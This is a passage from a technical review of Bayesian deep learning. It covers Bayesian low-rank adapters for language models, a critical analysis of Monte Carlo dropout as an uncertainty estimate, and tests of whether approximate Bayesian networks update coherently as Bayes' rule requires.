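*Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) addresses SGLD's sensitivity to step size. Microcanonical samplers move along a surface of constant energy, which lets them explore faster than standard HMC. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) investigates whether the noise from small batches can replace the noise these samplers normally add.

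### Posteriors over the adapters of language models

For language models with billions of weights, most researchers shrink the problem. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. If the adapter has rank 8, $A$ has 8 rows and $B$ has 8 columns, so together they contain 65,536 weights. A Bayesian adapter puts a distribution over $A$, $B$ or both, and treats $W_0$ as known.

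*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Laplace-LoRA, which fits a Laplace approximation with Kronecker factors to a trained adapter. Each adapter matrix has one tiny factor and one with 4,096 rows and columns, as many as the original weight matrix, so the method has to compress the larger factor further. Prediction uses the linearized network, so it needs derivatives as well as an ordinary forward pass. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies this requirement as a limit on the method's use.

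BLoB (Bayesian LoRA by Backprop) applies mean-field inference during fine-tuning. It gives each entry of $A$ a Gaussian and keeps $B$ as a single value, so that a sampled matrix is

$$W = W_0 + B\,(A_\mu + A_\sigma \odot \epsilon),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) shows what this means for the full matrix: the entries of $W$ are correlated, but they can vary only in the few directions that $B$ allows. ScalaBL goes further and places the distribution on a vector $s$ with one entry per rank, using $W = W_0 + B\,\text{diag}(s)\,A$. In the example above it needs 8 variances per matrix, against 32,768 for BLoB.

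Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB) avoids the extra training. It adds Gaussian noise to a trained adapter and searches for the largest noise level that keeps the loss on a reference dataset within a set tolerance. The tolerance therefore directly controls the width of the approximate posterior, and the search does not ensure that this width shrinks with more data at the rate Bayes' rule requires.

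Methods from 2026 extend these ideas. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) makes both $A$ and $B$ random and uses a learned transformation to produce distributions more flexible than a Gaussian. In *BaLoRA* (2026), the amount of noise depends on the input, and the average adapter can be merged into the original weights, so computing only the mean prediction adds no overhead. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses no adapters and estimates the curvature at a fixed model checkpoint.

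Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, measured memory and compute use on models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Sampling methods needed hardly more memory than an ordinary adapter, since they can process the samples one after another, but each prediction took ten runs of the full model. Laplace-LoRA needed no sampling runs, but its memory use grew steeply with model size. Training typically took only 5 to 20 minutes.

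All these adapter methods model uncertainty about the correction learned in fine-tuning, but not about the pretrained weights $W_0$. If the model learned something false in pretraining and the fine-tuning data didn't cover it, ten sampled adapters may well all produce the same wrong answer.

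## Does Monte Carlo dropout measure what an agent does not know?

Dropout, which Nitish Srivastava and colleagues described in 2014, was designed to reduce overfitting, not to measure uncertainty. At each training step, the program sets the outputs of a random subset of the network's units to zero, then adjusts the remaining weights. The network memorizes less because no unit can depend on any particular other unit. After training, the program usually makes a single prediction with every unit switched on and the weights scaled down to compensate.

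Monte Carlo dropout leaves the random deletion on. The user runs the same input through the network $T$ times, with a fresh random mask each time, and collects predictions $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_T$. Their mean $\bar{y}$ is the forecast, and its variance is

$$\text{Var}(y^*) \approx \underbrace{\frac{1}{\tau}}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t^2 - \bar{y}^2}_{\text{epistemic}},$$

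where $\tau$ is the precision of the noise in the data, or one divided by its variance. Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, used 1,000 passes to draw their figures but got reasonable estimates from ten. The passes can run in parallel and training does not change, so anyone with a dropout-trained network can have an uncertainty estimate almost for free. This explains much of the method's popularity, which has lasted. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) still recommends it as easy to implement and computationally inexpensive.

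It helps to know what the spread consists of. Suppose dropout acts only on the last hidden layer, whose units have outputs $h_i(x)$ and trained output weights $m_i$. If $r$ is the dropout rate, the variance over random masks is

$$r(1-r)\sum_i \big(m_i\,h_i(x)\big)^2.$$

Each term is the square of one unit's contribution to the prediction. The spread is larger when the prediction depends on a few units than when many contribute to it. The amount of data does not appear in the formula, so the spread can reflect what the network has not learned only if training puts that information into the weights.

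### The variational argument

Gal and Ghahramani argue that ordinary dropout training is already variational inference. Their 2016 paper derives this result for deep Gaussian processes, which stack Gaussian processes in layers. Their 2015 paper, *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference*, gives an easier version of the argument that applies directly to Bayesian neural networks.

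The first step is to choose the approximating distribution $q(\theta)$. Instead of giving each weight a Gaussian, they take the trained weight matrix $M_l$ of layer $l$ and set random columns of it to zero:

$$W_l = M_l\,\text{diag}(z_l), \qquad z_{l,j} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(1-r).$$

Drawing weights from $q$ is then the same as running the network with dropout. Only $M_l$ needs training, so the method avoids the doubling of parameters that Gaussian distributions require.

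The second step is to minimize the divergence from $q$ to the posterior by maximizing the ELBO, as in mean-field inference. Drawing one set of weights from $q$ for each training example gives an estimate of that example's expected log-likelihood. This requires one random mask per example, which dropout training already uses.

Next comes the prior. If each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $1/l^2$, the ELBO's penalty for moving away from it is approximately $\frac{(1-r)l^2}{2}\|M_l\|^2$ for each layer, plus a similar penalty on the biases and a term that depends only on $r$. The factor $1-r$ is there because a deleted weight is zero and incurs no penalty. With the dropout rate fixed, the last term is a constant and can be ignored. For regression with Gaussian noise, reversing the ELBO's sign and dividing by $\tau N$ leaves

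$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\tfrac{1}{2}(y_n-\hat{y}_n)^2 + \lambda\sum_l\|M_l\|^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{(1-r)\,l^2}{2\tau N},$$

with the bias penalty omitted. This is the ordinary dropout loss with weight decay, so the usual penalty on large weights again stands in for the prior.

$N$ appears twice, once in the average over examples and once in $\lambda$. The weight decay has to shrink in proportion to $1/N$, because a fixed prior counts for less as data accumulate. Many practitioners leave it constant instead. With $r = 0.1$, $l = 1$ and 1,000 examples, a weight decay of 0.00045 corresponds to a noise variance of 1. If the user keeps the same value for 100,000 examples, the formula gives a noise variance of 100, although the data are no noisier than before. (One can also hold the noise variance at 1 and conclude that the prior variance has shrunk a hundredfold, which is no more sensible.)

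Gal and Ghahramani supported the theory with tests on ten regression datasets. On all ten, dropout had a better test log-likelihood than an older variational method and probabilistic backpropagation, another approximate Bayesian method. But they chose $\tau$ to maximize the log-likelihood on validation data, so part of the score comes from tuning $1/\tau$, which adds the same variance at every input. On the Boston housing data, dropout scored −2.46, the same network without dropout −2.59, and probabilistic backpropagation −2.57. Dropout did help, but it also made the average predictions more accurate, and the score combines that gain with any improvement in the spread.

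### A network with one weight

The smallest possible example shows what the spread does as data accumulate. Let the prediction be a single weight times the input, and let every input be 1. The targets average 2, the dropout rate is 0.1, and there is no weight decay. When the unit is on, the network predicts $m$, and when it is off, it predicts 0. The expected loss on a target $y$ is

$$0.9\,(y-m)^2 + 0.1\,y^2.$$

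Only the first term depends on $m$, and its average over the targets is lowest at $m = 2$. So the trained network predicts 2 on 90% of passes and 0 on the other 10%. The mean prediction is 1.8, and the standard deviation is $2\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.6$, regardless of how many targets the network has seen.

Under a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and noise of variance 1, the exact posterior for the weight is Gaussian with mean $2N/(N+1)$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{N+1}$. This standard deviation is about 0.30 at $N=10$ and 0.03 at $N=1{,}000$. Dropout's spread is twice the correct value at $N=10$ and about 19 times the correct value at $N=1{,}000$.

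The spread in this example is always 30% of the network's prediction with the unit on. If the targets averaged 0, the spread would be 0 after a single observation. If the targets are temperatures that average 2 degrees Celsius, the spread is 0.6 degrees, and converting the same data to kelvin raises it to about 83 K. The exact posterior's standard deviation would be the same in both units.

Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked out the case of $K$ weights whose outputs add up. If the targets have mean $\bar{y}$, the trained network's dropout variance is

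$$\frac{K\,r(1-r)\,\bar{y}^2}{\big(K(1-r)+r\big)^2}.$$

With $K=1$ this gives the 0.6 above. With 100 weights the standard deviation drops to 0.067, again at any $N$, so a user can reduce the reported uncertainty ninefold just by widening the network. They checked the formula by training 500 weights on 3,200 targets with mean 10. At a dropout rate of 0.2, raising the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 10 increased the dropout variance from 0.058 to 0.076. An exact posterior with a broad prior would have had a variance of about 0.0003 at the lower noise level and 0.03 at the higher one. Changing the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.5 affected the dropout variance far more than the tenfold increase in noise did.

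They saw the same behavior in a larger network with nonlinear units. One variant, with a bias in its last layer, was trained on a noisy function with a constant mean. Training put the constant in the bias and drove the weights to zero, so the estimated uncertainty was also zero. For tasks with widely varying outputs, they advise using dropout only in the inner layers, because the nonlinear layers that follow can weaken the link between the size of a prediction and its spread.

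In a flexible network, dropout does have one way of learning from the data. For any training example, the expected loss over random masks is

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[(y-\hat{y})^2\big] = \big(y-\mathbb{E}_z[\hat{y}]\big)^2 + \text{Var}_z(\hat{y}).$$

Training therefore penalizes spread directly, but only at the training inputs. A network can learn to be steady where it has data and remain unsteady elsewhere, which is what a user would want. The penalty depends on where the data are but not on how many data points there are, because the loss is an average.

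### Duplicating the data

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves that, for any architecture, loss function and regularizer, and a fixed dropout rate, duplicating every example in the dataset leaves the optimal dropout distribution unchanged. This is because training minimizes the average of loss plus regularizer, and copying the data does not change that average. If an agent relies on dropout to estimate its uncertainty, the estimate therefore doesn't depend on whether the agent has seen a set of outcomes once or a thousand times.

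Under Bayes' rule, repeated outcomes do count as further evidence if they are independent. For the tool that succeeded 8 times and failed twice, a second batch of ten calls with the same counts would move the belief from Beta(9,3) to Beta(17,5) and cut its standard deviation from 0.12 to 0.09.

The lemma assumes that the regularizer's strength relative to the data does not depend on $N$, because Osband and colleagues place the regularizer inside the average. Foong and colleagues point out that the invariance requires a fixed dropout rate and a fixed regularizer, whereas the variational derivation makes weight decay shrink as the dataset grows. A defender can fairly reply that the lemma describes how people commonly use dropout, not what the theory prescribes.

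In the one-weight example, using the weight decay that the theory prescribes does not make the spread shrink as data are added. The prescribed value is $0.45/N$, and the best weight becomes $m = 2N/(N+1)$, which happens to be the exact posterior mean. The spread is still 30% of that weight, or 0.55 at $N=10$. Duplicating those ten examples now changes the distribution, but it raises the spread to 0.57, and by $N=1{,}000$ the spread has reached 0.60. More data weaken the prior, so the weight grows and the spread grows with it. More generally, the weight decay vanishes as $N$ increases, so the network approaches the one that the user would have trained without weight decay, and nothing in that limit makes the spread go to zero. The lemma's assumption doesn't fit the variational theory, but its practical conclusion still holds as long as the dropout rate is fixed.

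Osband and colleagues also trained a small network with two hidden layers of 20 units on increasing amounts of data. Its dropout uncertainty did not narrow as the data grew, but the spread of an ensemble trained on resampled data did. When Foong and colleagues let a network with dropout choose which examples to label next, it neglected many clusters of data because its uncertainty stayed high in clusters it had already sampled heavily.

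### Learning the dropout rate

If the fixed rate is the problem, one can let the data set it. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that the rate has to fall to zero as data accumulate and propose a way to learn it during training. They restore the term that the original derivation could ignore. For a layer with $K$ inputs, the penalty is now

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{l^2(1-r)}{2}\|M\|^2 - K\,H(r)\right], \qquad H(r) = -r\log r-(1-r)\log(1-r).$$

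$H(r)$ is the entropy of the random mask and is highest at $r = 0.5$. This term pushes the dropout rate up toward one half, while fitting the data pushes it down. Since only the penalty is divided by $N$, it matters less relative to the data fit as the dataset grows.

There is one technical obstacle. Gradient descent needs to know how a small change in $r$ affects the loss, but a unit is either on or off. The method replaces this switch with a continuous one,

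$$\tilde{z} = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{r}{1-r}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right), \qquad u \sim \text{Uniform}(0,1),$$

and multiplies the unit's output by $1-\tilde{z}$. At a low temperature $t$, such as 0.1, $\tilde{z}$ is nearly always close to 0 or 1, but it varies smoothly with $r$. Its distribution is called the Concrete distribution, hence the name.

Gal and colleagues tested this on points scattered around a straight line, using three hidden layers of 1,024 units. As the dataset grew from 10 to 10,000 points, the learned dropout rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the epistemic uncertainty shrank. The duplicate-data lemma no longer applies, because the rate now depends on $N$. But the uncertainty may not shrink at the right speed. When the data increase a thousandfold, the exact posterior standard deviation for the slope of a line falls about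 32-fold. A unit's dropout noise, relative to its average output, is $\sqrt{r/(1-r)}$, where $r$ is the dropout rate. This only halves when $r$ goes from 0.5 to 0.2, so changes in the weights would have to produce the rest of the reduction. Osband and colleagues note that Concrete Dropout has no guarantee on how fast it converges or on its error relative to exact inference.

In the one-weight example, the error goes the other way. Minimizing the full objective over both $m$ and $r$ gives

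$$\frac{1-r}{r} = \exp\!\left(\frac{N^2\bar{y}^2}{2(N+1)}\right).$$

With ten targets that average 2, the learned rate is so low that the unit would switch off about once in 79 million passes.

| Examples | Exact posterior | Dropout, rate 0.1, no weight decay | Dropout, rate 0.1, prescribed weight decay | Learned rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
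| 10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.60 | effectively 0 |

The entries are standard deviations. Those in the last column collapse because the right-hand side of the formula is exactly the posterior density at $m$ divided by the posterior density at 0. The learned rate therefore measures how plausible it is that the weight is zero, and ten observations are enough to settle that. Because $q$ allows only the values 0 and $m$, it cannot represent a weight of around 1.8, give or take 0.3. In a wide network each unit matters much less, so the rates fall far more slowly, as they did in the straight-line test. Even so, the learned rate responds to the data but does not necessarily give the posterior's width.

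Concrete Dropout is still useful because it saves users from retraining a large network for every candidate dropout rate. On nine regression datasets, its test log-likelihood was better than that of hand-tuned dropout on four and worse on five, in one case by only 0.01. These scores include a final re-estimate of the noise level. Without that step, Concrete Dropout did clearly worse on several datasets. In a simulated task where an agent learned to balance a pendulum on a cart, the learned dropout rates and the uncertainty of the agent's model both fell as the agent gathered experience. The agent earned as much reward as it did with a fixed rate of 0.1.

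### Objections to the Bayesian reading

Some critics object to the derivation itself. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, showed that the divergence it minimizes is undefined. Ghahramani also co-wrote the original argument. In the one-weight example, $q$ puts 90% of its probability on exactly $m$. A Gaussian prior gives every exact value zero probability, and so does the posterior. The divergence between $q$ and the posterior is therefore infinite for every $m$, so minimizing it can't select a value of $m$.

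The same paper supplies the best defense. Suppose one replaces each of the two points with a narrow Gaussian of width $s$. For a standard Gaussian prior, the divergence from the prior is then approximately

$$\frac{(1-r)\,m^2}{2} - H(r) - \log s + \text{constant}.$$

As $s$ shrinks, $-\log s$ grows without limit, but it doesn't depend on $m$ or $r$, so one can subtract it. This leaves the penalty that Gal and Ghahramani used. Hron and colleagues proved that this subtraction works in general and that a second repair, which puts the prior on a fine grid of values, leads to the same objective. They call it the quasi-KL divergence. The training procedure therefore stands, but the repaired objective may be a worse guide for choosing a prior. An ordinary variational objective is a reasonable guide because it is a lower bound on the log evidence. The repaired objective has a different bound and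 may favor priors that happen to suit dropout. Hron and colleagues suggest that this might explain why users usually have to find the prior's settings by trial and error on validation data.

Another objection from the same group applies only to Gaussian dropout, a variant that multiplies units by continuous noise. *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017) shows that its prior, proportional to $1/|w|$, generally leads to a posterior with infinite total probability, in which case there is no posterior to approximate. Ordinary dropout uses a Gaussian prior and does not have this problem.

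Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, criticise the shape of dropout's approximate posterior. They fitted a model with ten weights whose exact posterior they could calculate. Dropout can switch each weight on or off, so its approximate posterior consists of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ separate points. None of these points matched the true weights, which therefore had probability zero under dropout. The divergence from the exact posterior to the approximation was infinite for dropout, 3.2 for a mean-field Gaussian and 0.8 for the best Gaussian with correlations.

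The objection that dropout's finite set of points almost certainly excludes the true weights is weak on its own, because the same is true of a thousand samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and nobody would reject those for it. The objection to where dropout's points are is much stronger. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples gather where the posterior is high, whereas dropout's points are the trained weight vector and the copies of it that have some entries set to zero. For two weights trained to $(a, b)$, they are $(a,b)$, $(a,0)$, $(0,b)$ and $(0,0)$, regardless of the posterior's width or its number of peaks. Gal and Ghahramani describe $q$ as highly multimodal, while *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) reports the hypothesis that dropout samples a single mode of the posterior. These descriptions are compatible because dropout produces many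 separate points in weight space, all derived from one trained solution.

Le Folgoc and colleagues instead interpret dropout as a change to the model. Each weight gets an on-off switch, and the switches have a prior that favors sparse networks. Training fits a single value for each weight but doesn't update the switches on the data, so prediction draws them from their prior. On this reading, the random masks represent an assumption the user made before training. Concrete Dropout partly addresses this by fitting the switches' probabilities, though it fits only one per layer.

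A defender can still treat the dropout rate as a setting to tune and judge the result by its predictions, but users often tune it for something other than the quality of the uncertainty estimates. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* uses a rate of 12.5% because it maximized accuracy, which peaked at rates between 8% and 18%. Across that range, a unit's relative noise $\sqrt{r/(1-r)}$ rises from 0.29 to 0.47, so accuracy alone only loosely determines the size of the uncertainty. Tuning for validation log-likelihood is better, but it sets the overall level of uncertainty and cannot ensure that the uncertainty is higher at the right inputs.

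### Does the uncertainty widen away from the data?

Gal and Ghahramani's best-known figure suggests that Monte Carlo dropout measures what an agent does not know. They trained networks with up to five hidden layers of 1,024 units on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, then tested their predictions far beyond the data. None of the models, including a Gaussian process, continued the seasonal pattern correctly. The standard dropout network confidently predicted a value that made no sense, while Monte Carlo dropout with ReLU units gave a wide uncertainty band, much as the Gaussian process did. With tanh units, whose outputs can't exceed 1, the band stayed bounded.

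Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, ran a more controlled comparison of Monte Carlo dropout with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network. Their one-dimensional target was a sine wave plus a random quadratic curve, observed with noise of standard deviation 0.05 or 0.2. They used 15, 50 or 150 training points with inputs from −1.3 to 1.3, leaving out everything between −0.5 and 0.5. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units, a dropout rate of 0.15 on those layers and a weight decay of 0.0001. They sampled the Bayesian network's weights with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

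All three methods fitted the curve better as the data increased. The Gaussian process and the sampled network had narrow 95% intervals near the data and wider ones in the gap and beyond the ends. The dropout intervals had nearly the same width everywhere, even with more noise. More noise widened them somewhat near the data, as it did for the Gaussian process, whereas dropout did not respond to noise in Verdoja and Kyrki's linear case.

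The training data for the two-dimensional task had a circular hole, inside which the true function had ripples. The researchers used 500 training points for the Gaussian process and 10,000 for a dropout network with 124 units per layer, so that both fitted the observed region about equally well. The Gaussian process became uncertain in the hole, but the dropout network made large errors there with the same predicted variance as elsewhere.

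They also trained the one-dimensional dropout network from different random starts. Over four seeds, the mean squared error ranged from 0.14 to 0.33, but the flat variance profile was the same each time. When they pooled the predictions from several seeds, the combined uncertainty widened in the gap and beyond the data, because the networks' predictions differed most where there was no training data. Training the networks without dropout brought the combined uncertainty even closer to the Bayesian shape. The improvement therefore seems to come from the ensemble, which requires training several networks, something dropout was meant to avoid.

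These are toy problems with small networks and a single dropout rate, and Djupskås and colleagues say that further experiments are needed before anyone rejects the method outright. They also kept the weight decay fixed as the dataset grew from 15 to 150 points, contrary to the variational formula. In the *Deep Insights* chapter of his 2016 thesis, Yarin Gal advises using more parameters than the task seems to need and a higher dropout rate, because such networks can fit the data in more ways, so their predictions vary more in regions far from the data. By that standard, the 32 units per layer in these experiments may be too few.

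But network size probably doesn't explain the whole difference from the carbon dioxide result. Far outside the data, the outputs of ReLU units tend to keep growing with distance, and dropout's spread grows with them. Nothing similar makes them grow in a gap between data points. That fits what Foong and colleagues proved for dropout networks with one hidden layer and saw in deeper ones. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Lewis Smith and Gal, which found that dropout underestimates posterior uncertainty and leaves regions of spurious confidence. An agent that uses dropout may therefore get a useful warning about inputs far outside its experience but none about a gap within it.

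## Do approximate Bayesian networks update as Bayes' rule requires?

An agent that keeps learning needs more than a sensible posterior at the end of its first training run. The posterior also has to change correctly when new data arrive. Exact updating suggests three ways to check this in a network:

- Train on one batch of data, use the resulting posterior as the prior for a second batch, and compare the result with training on both batches together. Exact inference gives the same posterior either way. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (2024) accordingly describes Bayes' rule as a coherent framework for learning online.
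- Test the network on the first batch again after it has trained on the second. What it learned there should still count.
- Draw an imaginary outcome from the network's own forecast, update on it and note the new forecast. Over many separate draws, the new forecasts should average out to the old one, as the martingale property requires.

A network with two weights can fail the first two checks. Suppose both weights have standard Gaussian priors. The first batch gives a measured value of 2 for their sum, and the second gives 0 for the first weight alone. Both measurements have a noise variance of 0.01. Given both batches, the exact posterior has means of 0.02 and 1.96, which fit both measurements. Mean-field inference on the two batches together finds the same means and gets only the spread wrong.

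When mean-field inference updates on batches in sequence, it gets the means wrong too. After the first batch, both weights have means near 1, and the exact posterior also has a strong negative correlation between them, so if one weight is lower than expected, the other must be higher. Mean-field inference discards this correlation. When the second batch pulls the first weight down, the second weight doesn't rise to compensate, and the means end at 0.50 and 1.00. The network predicts a sum of 1.50 instead of 2 because it has partly forgotten the first batch, and it hasn't fully learned the second.

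An approximation that is slightly too narrow fails the third check. If a belief has variance 1 and an observation has noise variance 1, exact updating leaves a variance of 0.5 around the new mean. The new mean has a variance of 0.5 across the imaginary outcomes, so the total variance is still 1. If the approximation leaves only 0.45 around the new mean, the total falls to 0.95, which means the agent has become more certain by learning from its own guesses.

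Researchers usually measure forgetting by the loss of accuracy on old data, but this mixes forgetting with the effects of new evidence, which can justify changing predictions on old inputs and can also improve them. In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore define forgetting as any change in a learner's forecasts caused by an update that contains no new information. They test for it by updating the learner on data it has simulated itself, which is a version of the coherence check. They prove that exact Bayesian updating never forgets in this sense. Ordinary deep learning forgot in all the areas they tried, including regression, classification, generative modeling and reinforcement learning.

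### Failures in the common methods

In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025) ran all three kinds of test on approximate Bayesian networks, using synthetic regression problems and real image classification. They found strong evidence that variational inference, the Laplace approximation, SWAG and SGLD update inconsistently, forget old data when they learn in sequence and make incoherent predictions. They add in the lay summary that the networks can behave as if they had seen new data when they had not.

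These four methods get their posteriors in very different ways: from an optimized Gaussian, the curvature of the loss, the path of training and noisy sampling. The failures are therefore unlikely to come from a flaw in any one method. SGLD's failure is the most informative, because SGLD is guaranteed to sample the true posterior in the limit, and this evidently doesn't prevent failure at practical settings.

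Pituk and colleagues advise particular care in active learning, where a model chooses which data to label, in continual learning, where it learns tasks one after another, and in transfer learning, where it reuses what it learned on one task for another. All three depend on how a posterior changes. The study is weaker as a measure of how serious the incoherence is. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* that it compared scores on test data, not the forecasts themselves. Different forecasts can have the same score, so this comparison can miss some incoherence.

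### Measuring incoherence

Reason and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the earlier study, compare the forecasts directly. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average updated forecast and the current one, and let $V$ be the variance of the updated forecasts around their average. The incoherence ratio is

$$\Psi = \frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{V}.$$

$\Psi$ is zero for a coherent model, such as the agent at Beta(9,3) in the earlier example. Suppose an agent gives a tool a 75% chance of success on the next call. Its forecast would rise to 77% after an imaginary success and fall to 65% after an imaginary failure. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by the 75% and 25% chances of each outcome, is 74%, one point too low. Their standard deviation is 5.2 points, so $\Psi = 1/5.2^2 = 0.037$.

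In principle, a bookmaker who can trade with an incoherent agent at the agent's own odds, both before and after the update, can make a certain profit from the gap between the two forecasts. If the agent must always be able to cover its bets, its largest sure loss is $d/(1+d)$ of its wealth, where $d$ is the size of that gap. Here the loss is about 1% of the agent's wealth.

Reason and colleagues compared methods on 1,000 classification problems that they generated from random neural networks. They trained each method on 24 labeled points, then updated it on batches of five more. With three classes, a batch has only 243 possible labelings, so they could go through all of them.

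| Method | How it updated | Incoherence ratio (median) | Error before the update (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayes | Reweighted 8,192 candidate networks | 0 | 0.17 |
| IVON | Old posterior as new prior | 0.006 | 0.37 |
| Laplace, Kronecker-factored | Adjusted the Gaussian for the new points | 0.007 | 0.31 |
| Mean-field (Bayes by backprop) | Old posterior as new prior | 0.010 | 0.36 |
| Deep ensemble | More training on old and new points | 0.018 | 0.41 |
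| Laplace, full | Adjusted the Gaussian for the new points | 0.019 | 0.27 |
| Laplace, diagonal | Adjusted the Gaussian for the new points | 0.047 | 0.27 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | More training on old and new points | 0.117 | 0.48 |

The error is the average divergence of a method's forecasts from the true class probabilities. Monte Carlo dropout was the most incoherent method and also the least accurate. About 10% of the squared movement in its forecasts was a systematic shift, compared with about 0.6% for IVON. These figures depend on how each method was updated as well as on the method itself. Dropout received 50 further training steps and the ensemble 1,000. Both numbers were at the edge of the range that the researchers tried, so other settings might change the ranking. The ratio also depends on the problem, so these values cannot be compared with those from other datasets.

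The more accurate approximations were not always more coherent. The diagonal Laplace approximation was among the most accurate in the table but the second most incoherent. Methods derived from Bayesian principles could also be incoherent. In a separate test on real tabular data, BART, a Bayesian method that samples ensembles of decision trees, had a median ratio of 0.71, largely because its sampler explores too slowly. Logistic regression with a single best set of weights had a ratio of 0.007, about the same as its Laplace versions.

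Active learning shows how this can affect a decision. One standard formula for choosing the next data point subtracts the expected uncertainty after updating from the uncertainty of the current forecast. Another replaces the current forecast with the average updated forecast. The two formulas always agree for a coherent model, because those two forecasts are the same. Reason and colleagues used each formula to choose 100 points for a mean-field linear model. The model's average loss exceeded that of exact inference by 0.27 nats with the first formula, 0.16 with random selection and 0.008 with the second formula. The model's current forecasts were usable, but the first formula relies on them matching the average updated forecasts, and they did not.

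On the 1,000 classification problems, the two formulas gave different batches in 26% to 80% of cases, depending on the method. The harm from a disagreement was almost unrelated to the incoherence ratio and depended mainly on the model's accuracy. The ratio can therefore indicate that decisions are at risk, but it can't replace a test on held-out data.

### Passing on an HMC posterior

Kessler and colleagues tested whether crude approximations explain these problems. They began with variational continual learning, which uses each mean-field posterior as the prior for the next task. On handwritten digits that arrived in five pairs, a version with one shared output layer retained little more of what it had learned than a network with ordinary training did. They then replaced mean-field inference with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the usual reference method, to see whether a better posterior would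 preserve performance on the old tasks.

The network had ten hidden units and learned five small tasks in turn, each of which required it to separate two classes of points in a plane. For every task the researchers ran 20 chains and drew 10,000 samples from each. Samples alone can't serve as a prior, because the next run of HMC needs a probability density that it can evaluate and differentiate at any setting of the weights. They therefore fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the samples and used the mixture as the next prior. (They also tried normalizing flows, which are more flexible, but these proved numerically unstable.)

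A network trained with HMC on all five tasks together classified every test point correctly, so a posterior that solves all the tasks exists. When the network was trained on the tasks in sequence, it forgot earlier ones and did worse than variational continual learning with a separate output layer for each task. This suggests that the separate layers preserve old knowledge in that method and that the posterior contributes little. A second toy dataset gave similar results.

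The chains passed the usual convergence checks, and weights drawn from the mixture classified the current task as well as the HMC samples did. Kessler and colleagues conclude that the mixture removed probability from regions of weight space needed for the next task. This loss can't be detected until the next task arrives. If the mixture makes a region a million times less probable than it should be, the evidence for that region from the new data must be a million times stronger to compensate.

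Reason and colleagues show the same effect in a simpler model, a sparse Gaussian process, where the right answer is available for comparison. The model summarizes its data through the function's values at a limited number of chosen inputs. With up to 24 chosen inputs for 24 data points, the summary was practically exact, diverging from the full Gaussian process by less than a billionth of a nat. After an update on eight new points, the divergence was 0.005 nats, because the inputs chosen for the old data could not represent the new data as accurately. Choosing the inputs again from all 32 points reduced the divergence to 0.0000002 nats.

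Deep networks are also harder to update. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network that computes its posterior one layer at a time, with each layer's posterior depending on the weights sampled for earlier layers. New data change the early layers, so recomputing the later ones requires the original data. If the original data have been discarded, the network can keep the early layers as they are and update only the last. This approximation gets worse as the network gets deeper, because the new data update a smaller share of the weights.

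### Misspecified models and unbalanced tasks

Kessler and colleagues identify two other causes of forgetting that can occur even when inference is exact. One is a misspecified model, which can't represent the data under any setting of its parameters. Their example is the single-mean model described earlier, with data that average −1 in the first task and 1 in the second. The other is an imbalance in the amount of data from each task. With 110 observations from each task, the model's estimate ends near 0. With 20 from the first and 200 from the second, it ends near $(-20+200)/220 = 0.82$ and is almost useless for the first task. They derive a similar result for neural networks, assuming a Gaussian posterior, a quadratic loss and weights that drift slowly.

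Both of these are consistent with Bayes' rule. The single-mean model would also arrive at 0.82 if it saw all 220 observations at once or in any other order, so it passes the batch check. It loses accuracy on the first task because it has to describe two different means with one number. This also explains how Kessler can find that exact inference forgets while Sanati and colleagues prove that it can't. Kessler means that it loses accuracy on an old task, whereas Sanati and colleagues mean that it doesn't lose information.

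Imbalance seems to make misspecification worse rather than being a separate cause. A model with one mean per task, told which task each observation came from, would learn the first mean from its 20 observations and keep it however many observations from other tasks followed. Misspecification and imbalance therefore both call for a better model. The error in passing on the posterior is the only one of the three that calls for better inference and the only one that makes a network depart from Bayes' rule.

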